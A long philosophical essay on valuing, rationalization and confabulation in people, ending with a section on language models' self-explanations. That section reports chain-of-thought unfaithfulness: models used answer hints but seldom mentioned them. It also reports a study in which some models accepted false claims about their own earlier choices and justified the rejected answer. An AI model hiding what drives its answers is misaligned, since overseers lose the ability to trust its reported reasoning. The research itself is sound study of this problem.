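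In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalyzed the same data, comparing students by how free they said they had felt. Among those who had argued for the policy, only students who reported high freedom brought their attitudes into line with the essay. Pauer and colleagues take this as support for the original theory. But students weren't randomly assigned to feel more or less free, so the groups may have differed in other ways. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, a student who strongly opposes higher fees may resent the task, and so report less freedom, and also be unwilling to change their attitude. They also note that among students who wrote on a neutral topic, those who felt freer changed their attitudes less, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

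Another reason to doubt this reanalysis is that the reminder raised felt freedom by two points on a nine-point scale. If attitudes moved steadily with felt freedom, that increase should have changed them at least a little. A defender could reply that felt freedom matters only up to a threshold, which most instructed students had already passed. That is possible, but their average of 4.44, with a wide spread, means that many of them felt hardly any freedom. An experiment with several levels of pressure, including one that people feel as compulsion, would test this, though modern ethics rules may make it difficult to run.

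Other defenses concern details such as the pandemic, the length of the essays, and a short unrelated task that students did first. Sleegers and colleagues answer the last defense well. People are almost always doing something else beforehand, such as washing dishes, so a dissonance effect that a brief task can eliminate would rarely appear in ordinary life. An effect that rare would do little to support a critic who says that people *often* lack integration.

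### Choices that reveal preferences

The Harmon-Joneses also appeal to thousands of other studies consistent with the theory, and to an experiment in which the language model GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. Many of the human studies use a different procedure, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They typically rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The textbook explanation is that a close choice is uncomfortable because the rejected item has attractions too, and people relieve the discomfort by exaggerating the difference between the two items.

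In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise and choices reveal preferences that the first ratings missed. Suppose a hundred people each give two posters 6 out of 10. Half of them actually like the first poster at 7 and the second at 5, and the other half like them the other way round, so every first rating is off by a point. Each person then chooses the poster they prefer and rates both accurately the second time. The chosen poster's rating rises from 6 to 7 and the rejected one's falls from 6 to 5, though everyone likes both posters exactly as much as before.

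Chen and Risen tested whether choosing causes the change in rankings by having people rank the items twice before choosing. By the second ranking, the items people would later choose had already moved ahead of those they would reject, so the choice couldn't have caused that change. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* mentions doubts about the validity of the free-choice procedure as a reason to look for cultural differences in the induced-compliance data instead, since most earlier cross-cultural studies had relied on free choice.

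Researchers have since designed experiments that avoid this artifact, and a 2021 meta-analysis by Maya Enisman and colleagues still found in them that choosing affects preferences. But the older results are nearly useless for measuring how large the effect is. They also illustrate a mistake that matters for valuing. Some of the attitudes that seemed to change to fit people's choices were already there, and the choices expressed them, but the first questionnaire had measured them badly. Researchers had therefore counted causal integration as evidence of rationalization.

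### The flood that did not come

The most famous illustration of dissonance comes from a field study. In 1954, Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group undercover, along with paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers arrived, the committed believers kept their faith and began trying to win converts, which they had hardly done before.

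*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew it. The group had sought converts for months. Charles Laughead, a follower, had published letters about the prophecy in a magazine that autumn, and since April Martin had been receiving supposed messages that told her to spread the news. Kelly also finds the book inconsistent in what it counts as recruiting. It treats Martin's lecture of over an hour to a salesman of cemetery plots in early December as part of a quiet period, but her hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on December 18 as a sign of new zeal.

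The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry." On the night of the failure, he pressed them to admit that the prophecy was wrong and mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it. He then left, came back, and said his doubts were gone. Martin's best-known message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light, came only after this. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials. Even if the believers did double down that night, we can't tell what they would have done without the researchers' interference.

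Kelly is less convincing about what happened later. The group did break up, and two dozen later volumes of Martin's teachings neither describe nor defend the prophecy. But his evidence that Martin recanted includes her telling a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, even though she had sent her followers outside more than once to meet them. Laughead likewise suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Both remarks abandon the prophecy, but they also change what the believers had expected so that the failure looks smaller, which is much closer to rationalization than to admitting a mistake.

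The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly's focus on recruiting is narrow, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. He doesn't think the study's flaws undermine the concept of dissonance. The Harmon-Joneses largely agree, and add that the original theory never implied that believers always become more fervent or stay that way. They cite a 1975 study in which Christians who believed an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then expressed stronger faith in his divinity. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argues in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues made a bold prediction, saw it fail, and then sought converts to their theory.

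Dissonance theory does not depend on one case study, but a theory is hard to test if it is compatible with believers becoming more fervent, drifting away or reinterpreting what they had believed. For the question about valuing, the case shows the fairly ordinary fact that people often keep their general commitments after giving up the particular beliefs that expressed them. Martin and the Laugheads dropped a prediction tied to a specific date but remained interested in messages from space.

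### Moral judgments without reasons

Rationalization is broader than dissonance, since it can happen without any conflict to resolve. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, distinguishes it from confabulation by its main purpose, which is to justify oneself rather than to explain oneself. Jefferson imagines walking past a beggar in the icy rain, watching a friend stop to give him money, and telling herself that he would only have spent it on drugs. If she offers this as a justification but admits that she walked past because she was too cold to get out her wallet, she rationalizes without confabulating. More often people do both at once, because it is uncomfortable to think that one did the right thing by accident.

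The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral reasoning is usually rationalization after the fact. In his best-known example, a brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and suffer no psychological harm. Most people say this was wrong and mention birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, they run out of reasons but keep the judgment. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He concludes that an emotional reaction produced the judgment and that the reasons came afterwards.

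Edward Royzman and his colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2015, when they found that many participants didn't believe the story. A person who is told that sex between siblings will do no harm may still think it is likely to damage them, just as she might doubt that a drunk driver was certain to get home safely. Others thought incest was wrong whether or not it harmed anyone, which is a reason, even if an interviewer who asks only about harm won't accept it. Once Royzman and his colleagues accounted for both groups, very few participants seemed to have no reason. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later replied that this approach credits too many people with reasons, because people who agree with a principle when a researcher offers it often don't mention it unprompted or apply it consistently.

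Even if Haidt is right about the siblings, his participants don't clearly lack integration. Perhaps the story repels them because they value the bond between brothers and sisters. If so, that value produces both their feeling and their judgment, and only their explanation is poor, which is the reverse of the case of Helen's twin. Jefferson notes that people don't consider "it just feels wrong" a satisfactory answer, though it may be the true one.

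### When an invented reason becomes a real one

Fiery Cushman, in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), argues that inventing reasons for an act after the fact can be useful. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social custom, which often contain good sense that nobody has put into words. A person who rationalizes asks what beliefs and desires would have made her act reasonable, and then adopts them. Her account of why she acted is false, but it lets her use the good sense in her habits when she reasons.

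Suppose that Ines first rang Ruth every week only because her mother had taught her to keep in touch with people. When someone asks her why she calls, she says that the friendship matters to her. She may have invented this reason for the calls, but she now thinks of the friendship as something that matters, and this later becomes a real reason for her to turn down the job abroad.

Cushman's argument works only when the original behavior made some sense. People can learn from a custom such as keeping in touch with friends, but a shopper who chooses stockings because of their position on a table, and then adopts a new belief about sheerness to explain her choice, has learned something false. Cushman can allow for such errors because his argument requires only that rationalization be useful on the whole. Whether it is depends on how often people's unreasoned behavior is worth learning from,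 which would be very hard to measure.

Jefferson discusses a related argument by the philosopher Jesse Summers. A man gives money to a beggar because he is afraid of him, but tells himself that it is good to help people in need. When he meets another beggar around the corner, he feels some pressure to give again, or at least to explain why this case is different. In the same way, Helen's twin might begin to read the labels on her meat because she has told people that she does.

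But Jefferson warns that the same pressure can make people worse. The woman who told herself that beggars spend their money on drugs may go on to refuse every beggar she meets. She has adjusted her standards to her behavior, so her attitudes and conduct are now very consistent. This pressure toward consistency is also less certain than the argument requires. Jefferson supports it partly with the literature on dissonance, including the experiment with the pegs. The experiment with swapped political answers is better evidence, because people who had given reasons for an opinion they never held still leaned toward it a week later.

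### What the objection can still use

Dissonance research is unlikely to supply examples of people who value something but lack integration. A person feels conflicted about arguing for higher fees only if her opinion of the fees is connected to her feelings and to her awareness of what she is doing. The students studied by Vaidis and colleagues reported this conflict. The researchers chose the fee increase partly because students in a preliminary survey rated it important. After arguing for it for five minutes, the students still opposed it, with an average below 3 on a scale that runs to 9. This is better evidence that attitudes people care about withstand a little pressure than that they collapse.

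A critic should therefore stop relying on the effect of choice, the doomsday group and the older free-choice experiments. Moral dumbfounding is still in dispute, and it mostly concerns how well people can explain themselves. The critic can still use the finding that arguing for a position shifts people's stated attitudes slightly toward it, whatever the mechanism. The experiments with swapped photographs and survey answers are also good evidence that people supply reasons after the fact and believe them. None of this establishes that the strict version of the criterion would rule out most of people's values. That claim depends more on the gaps between attitudes and behavior.

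Rationalization makes self-description a worse guide to valuing in one situation, when people have just defended their own behavior. If a researcher asks Helen how much animals matter to her just after she has defended eating meat, her answer is likely to be less reliable than at other times.

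## Whether inconsistent people still have values

Most people who know Helen would say she cares about animals, even after hearing her defend what she eats. Anyone who agrees has to give up part of the strict criterion. The alternative is to keep the criterion and conclude that Helen, like nearly everyone else, values much less than she seems to.

### Minds without depths

The behavioral scientist Nick Chater comes close to accepting that conclusion. In *The Mind Is Flat*, he argues that inner beliefs and desires have never guided anyone, any more than guardian angels have. Readers can argue about why Anna Karenina threw herself under a train, though she is a fictional character with no motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater imagines a real Anna who survives and explains herself in a Swiss sanatorium. He thinks she would be making up an interpretation to fit what she did, just as the readers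 do, and that we all do this constantly. The experiments with swapped photographs fit his view, since people defended faces they had rejected as fluently as faces they had picked.

Improvisation alone would not explain how people keep friends for twenty years. Chater explains this stability by precedent. He says people improvise each thought by adapting earlier ones and try to stay "in character," much as a judge decides a new case by looking at old ones. In a 2018 Nautilus interview, *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths*, he adds that past experiences create habits of thought, some of which are very hard to break.

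Precedent explains a good deal about long-term projects. A woman who has spent nine years restoring a boat has hundreds of precedents for going to the boatyard on a Saturday. But the man with the kitchen radio had thirty years of precedents and didn't miss the radio when it broke, whereas the woman would be desolate if the boat burned down. Precedent alone can't explain this difference, which is the one a theory of valuing most needs to explain.

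Chater's account of grief might explain part of it. He told Nautilus that grief probably involves a breakdown in a person's understanding of her life. The death of a partner or child was not in the script, and she has to write a new one. This fits some of what bereaved people describe, but it fits less well when a man dies at ninety-four after a long illness. His death follows the script closely, and his daughter still grieves. A surprise promotion can also upset someone's plans as thoroughly as a death, but people don't mourn it. Nor does the account explain why Ines's idea of her future includes Ruth, and the obvious explanation is that she cares about Ruth.

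Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, admire the first half of Chater's book but complain that the second half reintroduces mental depths. By the end, he compares thoughts to drops of water running down to the sea, each cutting its channel a little deeper. Such a channel sounds much like a disposition, and the surface account of valuing needs only dispositions. So if Chater is right, he has refuted the layer account but left the surface account largely intact.

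He also gives advice that a surface theorist could accept. People sometimes look inside themselves for the love they think they ought to feel for a partner, fail to find it, and end the relationship. If valuing is a matter of dispositions, this is a bad way to check, because a disposition may not be apparent when someone looks for it.

### Preferences made on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic provide more specific evidence for doubting that people have settled preferences. In the early 1970s, they offered gamblers at a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. The average returns are the same:

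Safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

Gamblers chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent priced the long shot higher.

This inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet but thinks it is worth 8 chips and the long shot 12. An experimenter could sell her the long shot for 12 chips, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8. She would have lost four chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter could start again. Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* that some participants kept to the pattern and could be made to lose money repeatedly in this way. Two economists,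 David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the evidence for these preference reversals but reproduced them. Later researchers eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Slovic thinks the form of the question produces most of these reversals. Naming a price draws attention to the amounts, while choosing draws attention to the odds. He describes similar results for things people care about more deeply than a casino bet. When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others had to fill in a missing figure that would make the programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4 percent would have picked the program that saved more lives. In another study, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer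 but to put a higher price on the computer.

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. He applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, including those about jobs and surgery, so someone who thinks people have settled values can't dismiss it as a point about trivial choices. Ines might well have had no fixed view of how much salary would make up for seeing less of Ruth until an employer offered her the job.

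People in these studies lack a fixed rate of exchange between the things they care about. Those who compared the safety programs could have cared about both lives and money throughout, while the form of the question changed how much weight they gave each. Slovic's explanation relies on something like this. He thinks people who have to choose favor the option that does better on the dimension they consider more important, because this gives them a good reason for their choice. They could hardly do so if nothing was more important to them beforehand.

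There is also some evidence that constructed preferences are temporary. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that changed while people were making a decision returned to baseline within a week, and within fifteen minutes in a second experiment. A baseline preference need not be a value, but it at least existed before the decision and returned after it.

Under the strict criterion, a person whose ranking of clean air depends on the question she is asked does not value it, but under the graded criterion she still may. She may care enough about clean air to vote for it, worry about her child's asthma and avoid driving, yet have no idea what it is worth in dollars.

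### Valuing what one does not judge good

Another way to show that inconsistent people have values is to require fewer things to agree. Kubala would drop the requirement that a person judge the thing to be valuable. His example is Rafael, who thinks that professional athletes are paid too much for the good they do, that fans invent rivalries which sometimes turn violent, and that spectators are mostly wasting their time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael gets caught up in the excitement. He watches matches in pubs, learns about the German players and discusses them with friends. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final and disappointed when Germany loses, and he thinks these feelings fit what happened.

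Rafael therefore has three of Scheffler's four elements and lacks only the belief that football is valuable. At first he doesn't notice how much he has come to care. When someone later points it out and asks whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no.

Perhaps Rafael really values the buzz of the tournament, which he could consistently judge good because it brings people together. Kubala suggests watching what Rafael does once the tournament is over. If he still follows matches and cares who wins, he values football. Someone might also insist that Rafael must implicitly believe football is valuable. Kubala replies that only Rafael's feelings and motivation would justify attributing this belief to him. They would then be the more basic evidence that he values football, and the belief would add little.

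Kubala is less convincing when he argues that feelings can seem merited without a belief that their object is good. His example is that we think anger at an insult is merited, although we don't think the insult is good. But we do think the insult is bad. Likewise, if Rafael thinks his disappointment is merited, he seems to think that Germany's defeat matters at least a little. Perhaps he believes football is valuable for him but not in general. Kubala rejects a similar suggestion about trashy television because anyone could be attached to the same show in the same way, whereas only he can have his relationship to his childhood doll. This doesn't seem decisive, because many people can each find the same song important in their own lives.

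Kubala limits his claim to things that people merely fail to find valuable. Huckleberry Finn is a harder case, because he thinks helping Jim is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim, then lies to two slave hunters to protect him and feels guilty afterwards. Later he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, but he remembers how kind Jim has been on the river and tears it up, expecting to go to hell for it.

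Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit for helping Jim. Vargas (2018) notes in *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values* that Arpaly's theory can credit someone for responding to a consideration even if he doesn't think of it as moral. Huck can respond to Jim's kindness and humanity, which really are reasons to help Jim, while believing that he is only being weak. His mistake is in his theory of what he ought to do.

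Huck judges that helping Jim is wrong, but he doesn't judge that Jim is worthless as a friend, and his memories suggest that he thinks the opposite. So he may even have the belief on Scheffler's list. His caring conflicts only with his verdict about how to act, and people quite often value something that they think duty requires them to give up.

Even if valuing something doesn't require judging it good, that needn't mean the kleptomaniac values stealing. He acts against his judgment, as Huck does, but his urge to steal has little to do with anything else he cares about, whereas Huck lies because of affection, memory and his sense of how bad he would feel if he betrayed Jim. A graded criterion can therefore count a person as valuing something that their judgment doesn't support, or even opposes, if their feelings, reasoning and conduct support one another and help produce what they do.

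The normative criterion gives the wrong results here. Rafael fails it because he sees no conflict to repair, although he clearly cares about football. Huck passes because the conflict torments him, but he would also have passed if he had sent the letter and then trained himself to stop caring about Jim.

### Values without a life story

Some philosophers link valuing to a person's view of her life as a whole. Ronald Dworkin distinguished interests in having pleasant experiences from "critical interests," which come from what a person values or cares about, such as a parent's interest in her child's success. He thought critical interests require a sense of one's whole life, which dementia eventually destroys. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes the claim that demented patients can no longer form them.

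The disagreement affects medical decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who valued independence above everything and was adamant that doctors should not prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Now that she has it, she no longer cares about independence, but she cares about her family. Dworkin would give priority to her earlier wishes, because she can no longer run her life by her own values. Jaworska holds that she can still value things, so her present values should guide her care.

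The encyclopedia entry separates the ability to value from the ability to act on one's values in complicated circumstances. A patient whose short-term memory is failing may still be convinced that helping others is good but be unable to work out how to do it. Someone else can help the patient act on that conviction. For example, if the patient wants to take part in a study because it might help people, the research team can arrange the appointment and the taxi.

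If Jaworska is right, a person doesn't need a coherent life story to value something. The woman who once prized independence now contradicts her earlier account of herself, and she may not be able to explain how she changed. But if she brightens when her daughter arrives, frets when her daughter is late, and says that family is what matters, her present attitudes fit together well. Unlike Barak, who in his depression kept the claim to value his partnership but lost nearly everything else, she has kept the feelings and the conviction and has mainly lost the means to act on them. If she would happily talk to her daughter whenever a nurse dialed the number, she still has the tendency to act as well.

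Valuing something requires a lasting tendency to care about it. A woman who forgets each visit from her daughter within the hour can still meet this requirement, because her tendency to care about her daughter can survive for years despite her memory loss.

Valuing is harder to distinguish from mere enjoyment in patients with dementia. A patient may be cheerful whenever a nurse plays a record but never miss the music when it stops. If she cares about her family, she should also show it when they are absent or in trouble, for example by worrying. These signs become harder to read as the disease progresses, and eventually nobody may be able to tell whether she values something or only enjoys it.

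Dworkin also argued that a person's earlier critical interests remain hers even when she can no longer understand them. He thought it makes sense, for example, to preserve a wooden boat for the sake of a dead sailor who loved it. That may be true, but the sailor no longer values the boat. So Dworkin could be right about which of a patient's wishes doctors should follow even if Jaworska is right about what the patient now values.

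The graded criterion gives a sensible result as long as it doesn't require an accurate life story or independent planning. The normative criterion doesn't give one, because a patient who can't remember her earlier values can't notice that they conflict with her present ones.

### Being wrong about the cause

A person can also be wrong about why she did something but right about what she values. The shopper who picked among identical stockings because of their position may still care about quality.

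The same defense works badly for a biased recruiter. In The Brains Blog's *Confabulation*, Lisa Bortolotti imagines recommending Tim over Arya for a research job on the grounds that he is more confident and has more relevant experience. In the example, Arya is just as confident and experienced, and Bortolotti prefers Tim because of negative associations she doesn't know she has with Arya's ethnicity and appearance.

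The recruiter's choice casts doubt on whether she values fair hiring, while the shopper's choice in the stockings study casts almost none on whether she values quality. The two cases look alike at first, because in both the options were equally good, something other than merit decided between them, and the person sincerely gave a respectable reason.

One difference is that using ethnicity to break a tie conflicts with caring about fair hiring, while using position to break one is compatible with caring about quality. The cases may also differ when the options are unequal. The shopper would presumably reject a torn pair on the right, but the recruiter might still choose Tim if Arya were slightly better, letting ethnicity override merit.

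Researchers could test how much merit drives recruiters' choices by giving them applications that differ only in the apparent ethnicity of the name, then gradually improving the less favored one until recruiters chose it. If a trivial improvement were enough, merit would be the main influence on their choices. But if that applicant needed five more years of experience, recruiters would mostly be choosing on something other than merit, even if they sincerely believed otherwise.

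With a graded criterion, we can assess each of the recruiter's values separately. She may never recommend anyone unqualified, which is evidence that she values competence. But her supposed concern for fairness has no effect in the situation where it should make a difference, so there is much less reason to say she values fairness. A mistake about causes is harmless when the real cause is irrelevant to the value and the value still guides the choices it bears on.

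### Stories that people live up to

Bortolotti sees some benefits even in the recruiter's false explanation. It preserves her self-image as a competent and coherent decision maker, and it connects her choice to values that can guide later choices. The other panelists can also check her claim that Tim has more experience by comparing the two résumés, whereas they would have little to compare if she said she just prefers him.

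The Brains Blog's *Authoring choices and constructing the self* argues that giving reasons for an important attitude helps people see how it relates to their other attitudes and revise it in light of new evidence. It accepts psychologists' evidence that we often get those reasons wrong, but argues that giving them can still help us gain some control over our attitudes.

Several philosophers have defended a more general version of this view, that describing oneself is partly a way of shaping what one does next. David Velleman argues that people want to make sense to themselves, and so tend to act in ways that fit the stories they tell about themselves. Victoria McGeer compares people's statements of their beliefs and desires to commitments, because others will expect them to live up to what they say. Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin apply this idea to confabulation. A shopper who says she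 chose stockings for their sheerness may be wrong about why she chose them, but her statement can still succeed as a commitment if she goes on to look for sheerness.

In *Bugs and features*, Baggini reports a similar argument by the philosopher Kathleen Murphy-Hollies. When people discover that they don't match their own descriptions of themselves, they can change either the description or the behavior. To do this well, they need to be curious about what is really influencing them and willing to listen to others. They also need enough confidence not to abandon a self-description at the first challenge, but not so much that they defend it against compelling evidence. Murphy-Hollies thinks confabulation at least starts this process, whereas a person who is dumbfounded has nothing to work with. Baggini accepts that saying "I don't know, let me think about it" might be a better start than either,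 but doubts that people who stopped to check everything they said could say very much.

On these views, people should work toward coherence but need not have achieved it already. But a person can become more coherent by changing her conduct to fit a false story about herself. After saying that confidence matters most, the recruiter might give it more weight in later decisions and keep finding it in people who resemble Tim. Her judgments, conduct and self-description would fit together better over time, but applicants like Arya would be no better off.

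Elly Vintiadis raises a more serious case in response to Bortolotti. A woman whose partner is violent explains his behavior by saying that he had too much to drink, or that all couples have fights. Bortolotti suggests that telling this story gives other people a chance to challenge it, so the woman may eventually realize that he is abusing her. Vintiadis objects that where men commonly beat women, people may not challenge the story. The woman might then arrange her life around it, for instance by avoiding anything that might anger him. Bortolotti accepts that the benefits of confabulation are only potential and depend on the circumstances.

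The normative criterion therefore needs a rule for repairing conflicts. People should try to find out what actually moved them and change their stories when the evidence contradicts those stories. With this addition, the criterion is sensible advice for living with one's values. It is still a poor test of whether someone has any, because Rafael doesn't try to repair anything and the woman with dementia can't.

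### Agency without self-knowledge

Doris (2016), in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, accepts that people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their behavior. Many philosophers think that responsible agency typically requires accurate self-awareness, which would mean that we are seldom responsible for what we do. Doris rejects this requirement. He thinks people govern themselves to the extent that their behavior expresses their values (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Talking to Our Selves*).

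According to Vargas, Doris takes values to be desires that a person accepts as determining her practical plans and is willing to cite in defense of those plans. She can have such desires without knowing why she acted as she did yesterday.

Doris thinks people come to live by their values largely through conversation. Suppose Ines stayed in her old job mostly because she was afraid of moving, but tells everyone she stayed because of Ruth. Others have to find this believable, and they will expect her to act accordingly. Ruth will expect to see her and plan around it. Over time, Doris thinks, people who have to give such explanations shape their lives in ways that express their values.

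Vargas asks why these explanations should express values at all. Many are culturally acceptable excuses that people give to avoid awkward questions. A person may also give her boss one excuse and her mother another, but her values should be more stable than that. Doris could answer that an explanation expresses a value only if it later influences what the person plans and does. This seems right, but it makes that influence, or causal integration, the important condition. Conversation is one way to bring it about, but an unreliable one if everyone on the hiring panel shares the recruiter's bias.

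Huck is also a problem for Doris's definition. He ends up planning his life around helping Jim, but he wouldn't cite his affection for Jim in defense of the plan, because he thinks nothing could justify it. Rafael fits the definition better, because he plans his evenings around football and would happily explain that there is a match on.

*Acting without knowledge*, a 2018 commentary, questions whether psychological effects that a person is unaware of can express her values. Some surely can. When Rafael arranged to meet friends for matches, he was expressing how much he cared about football, though he didn't realize it until someone pointed it out. The recruiter's hidden associations are different, because she would disown them if she knew about them and they work against what she is trying to do. Whether an influence expresses a value depends more on how it fits with the person's other concerns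 than on whether she has noticed it.

The remaining issue is how often people's values influence their decisions. Doris argues that once we find one arbitrary influence on a decision, we have to admit that there may be many more, which could have a large combined effect. Vargas replies that, by the same reasoning, finding one rational influence means there may be many more of those too. He adds that most actions have many connected causes, so finding one that a person wouldn't accept as a reason doesn't show that she would reject them all.

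Vargas also suggests that accurate self-reflection could be an ideal even if it isn't a requirement. Perhaps ideal romantic love includes accepting everything about another person, but couples who fall short of this, as nearly all do, can still love each other. A defender of the strict criterion could likewise treat complete agreement among a person's attitudes as an ideal of valuing, which Helen approaches without reaching. Complete agreement is more plausible as an ideal than as a test, though even the ideal may be too demanding. It is hard to see what Rafael would gain by either persuading himself that football is a worthy pursuit or giving it up.

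## How language models explain their own choices

Rafael's friends could tell that he cared about football by watching how he spent his evenings. But someone who uses a chatbot usually sees only what it writes, and if she asks why it recommended one thing over another, the answer is more text. So it matters whether a language model's explanations are faithful, meaning that they name the factors that actually produced the choice. A model that gave fluent but unfaithful explanations would resemble Helen's twin, whose story about farms fits her stated values but has nothing to do with what she buys.

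### Sums and hints

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported tracing how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the approximate total, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

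A likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying, written by and for people, but the model had to develop its own method for getting sums right. People can also misdescribe their own skills. Many cyclists would say they turn left by steering left, though they first steer slightly right to make the bicycle lean. Nobody would take this mistake as a reason to doubt that they want to go left.

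Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything already in the conversation. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence it, unlike an explanation written afterwards. This makes it possible for the reasoning to be faithful, but doesn't guarantee that it is.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic gave two models, DeepSeek R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questions that included hints about the answers. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time, and R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

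The shoppers who chose among identical stockings never volunteered that position had influenced them. The models did rather well by comparison, but the influence on them was easier to notice, because the hint was a sentence in the text they were answering. The shoppers probably had no way of noticing the effect of position. One could defend the models as Sandis defends the shoppers, by supposing that the hint made an answer look right and that the model then settled on it for the reasons it gave. This is believable when the hint is correct, but when it is wrong the model has to reason badly to reach the hinted answer. It is then more natural to think that the model produced the reasoning to support an answer it had already taken from the hint.

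The result applies to questions that the models could answer without writing anything out. On a harder problem, a model may need the written steps to reach an answer, and those steps are then more likely to show what it is doing. The test also works only on models that use the hints. Anthropic has since written that its newer models no longer use such hints. If so, they have no use of hints to leave out of their explanations, and the test can't show whether their reasoning is faithful. Whether models use hints may depend on which ones researchers try.

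### Defending the answer they had rejected

People shown swapped photographs explained choices they had never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same swap on people and language models, using pairs of chatbot answers instead of faces.

Fifty people recruited online each read twenty pairs of answers and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and they had to justify the choice. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and thirty-nine of the fifty objected to none. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet itself, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate."

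Most of the other justifications were less embarrassing. Wu sorted them by which answer they seemed to describe:

| What the justification described | Number out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The participant objected to the swap | 18 |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 69 |
| The swapped answer | 42 |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 |

Among the justifications that clearly described one answer or the other, about 62 percent described the real choice. The people who wrote them hadn't objected to the swap, but their original judgment still shaped what they wrote, as with the man in the photograph study who praised a smile that only his real choice had. Nine participants who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. People paid to finish tasks have little reason to stop and complain, so 91 percent probably overstates how many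 were fooled.

The participants may also have had very weak preferences, since probably no one values one paragraph about Lucifer over another. They agreed with the judgments already recorded for these pairs only 56 percent of the time, and guessing would have given about 50 percent.

Wu studied this task because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answer is better. In a further experiment, Wu reversed some of these judgments at random before using them to train two small models that score answers. Reversing a tenth of them lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might easily overlook the damage. This is a good reason to worry about bad labels, but choice blindness doesn't itself produce them, because participants chose before the swap and a developer would record their original choice.

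Wu then tested fifteen models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Cohere's Command-A, two DeepSeek models (V3 and R1), two Gemini models (2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash), three Llama models, two Mistral models and three Qwen models. Each model picked the better of two answers and gave its reasons. Wu next calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 percent of the time.

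When a model did accept a preference it had not expressed, it could justify it as fluently as a person. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu told the model that it had preferred this answer, it praised the answer for being focused and clear.

The nine models could reread their earlier replies, which were still in the conversation. This gave them an advantage over the people, who had no record of what they had picked and did not see the two answers side by side. The models seem to recognize their own choices much better than the people did, but a person with a transcript would presumably have caught most of the swaps too.

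Wu tested how much the models relied on this record by having them give only a choice, without reasons, in the first reply. Acceptance of the false account rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 percent to 51.7 percent, even though the model could still read its original choice. Acceptance fell in one model, and six continued to reject nearly every false account. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring. That fits R1 well, since it apparently needed a long passage, rather than a single letter, contradicting the false account to reject it reliably. It fits the six steady models less well, and Wu allows that they may have reevaluated the two answers.

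Either way, the experiment can't show whether a model has any access to its choices apart from the text, because the text always contained them. Consulting a record isn't in itself a failure of self-knowledge. A person might sensibly check an old email to find out why she turned down a job.

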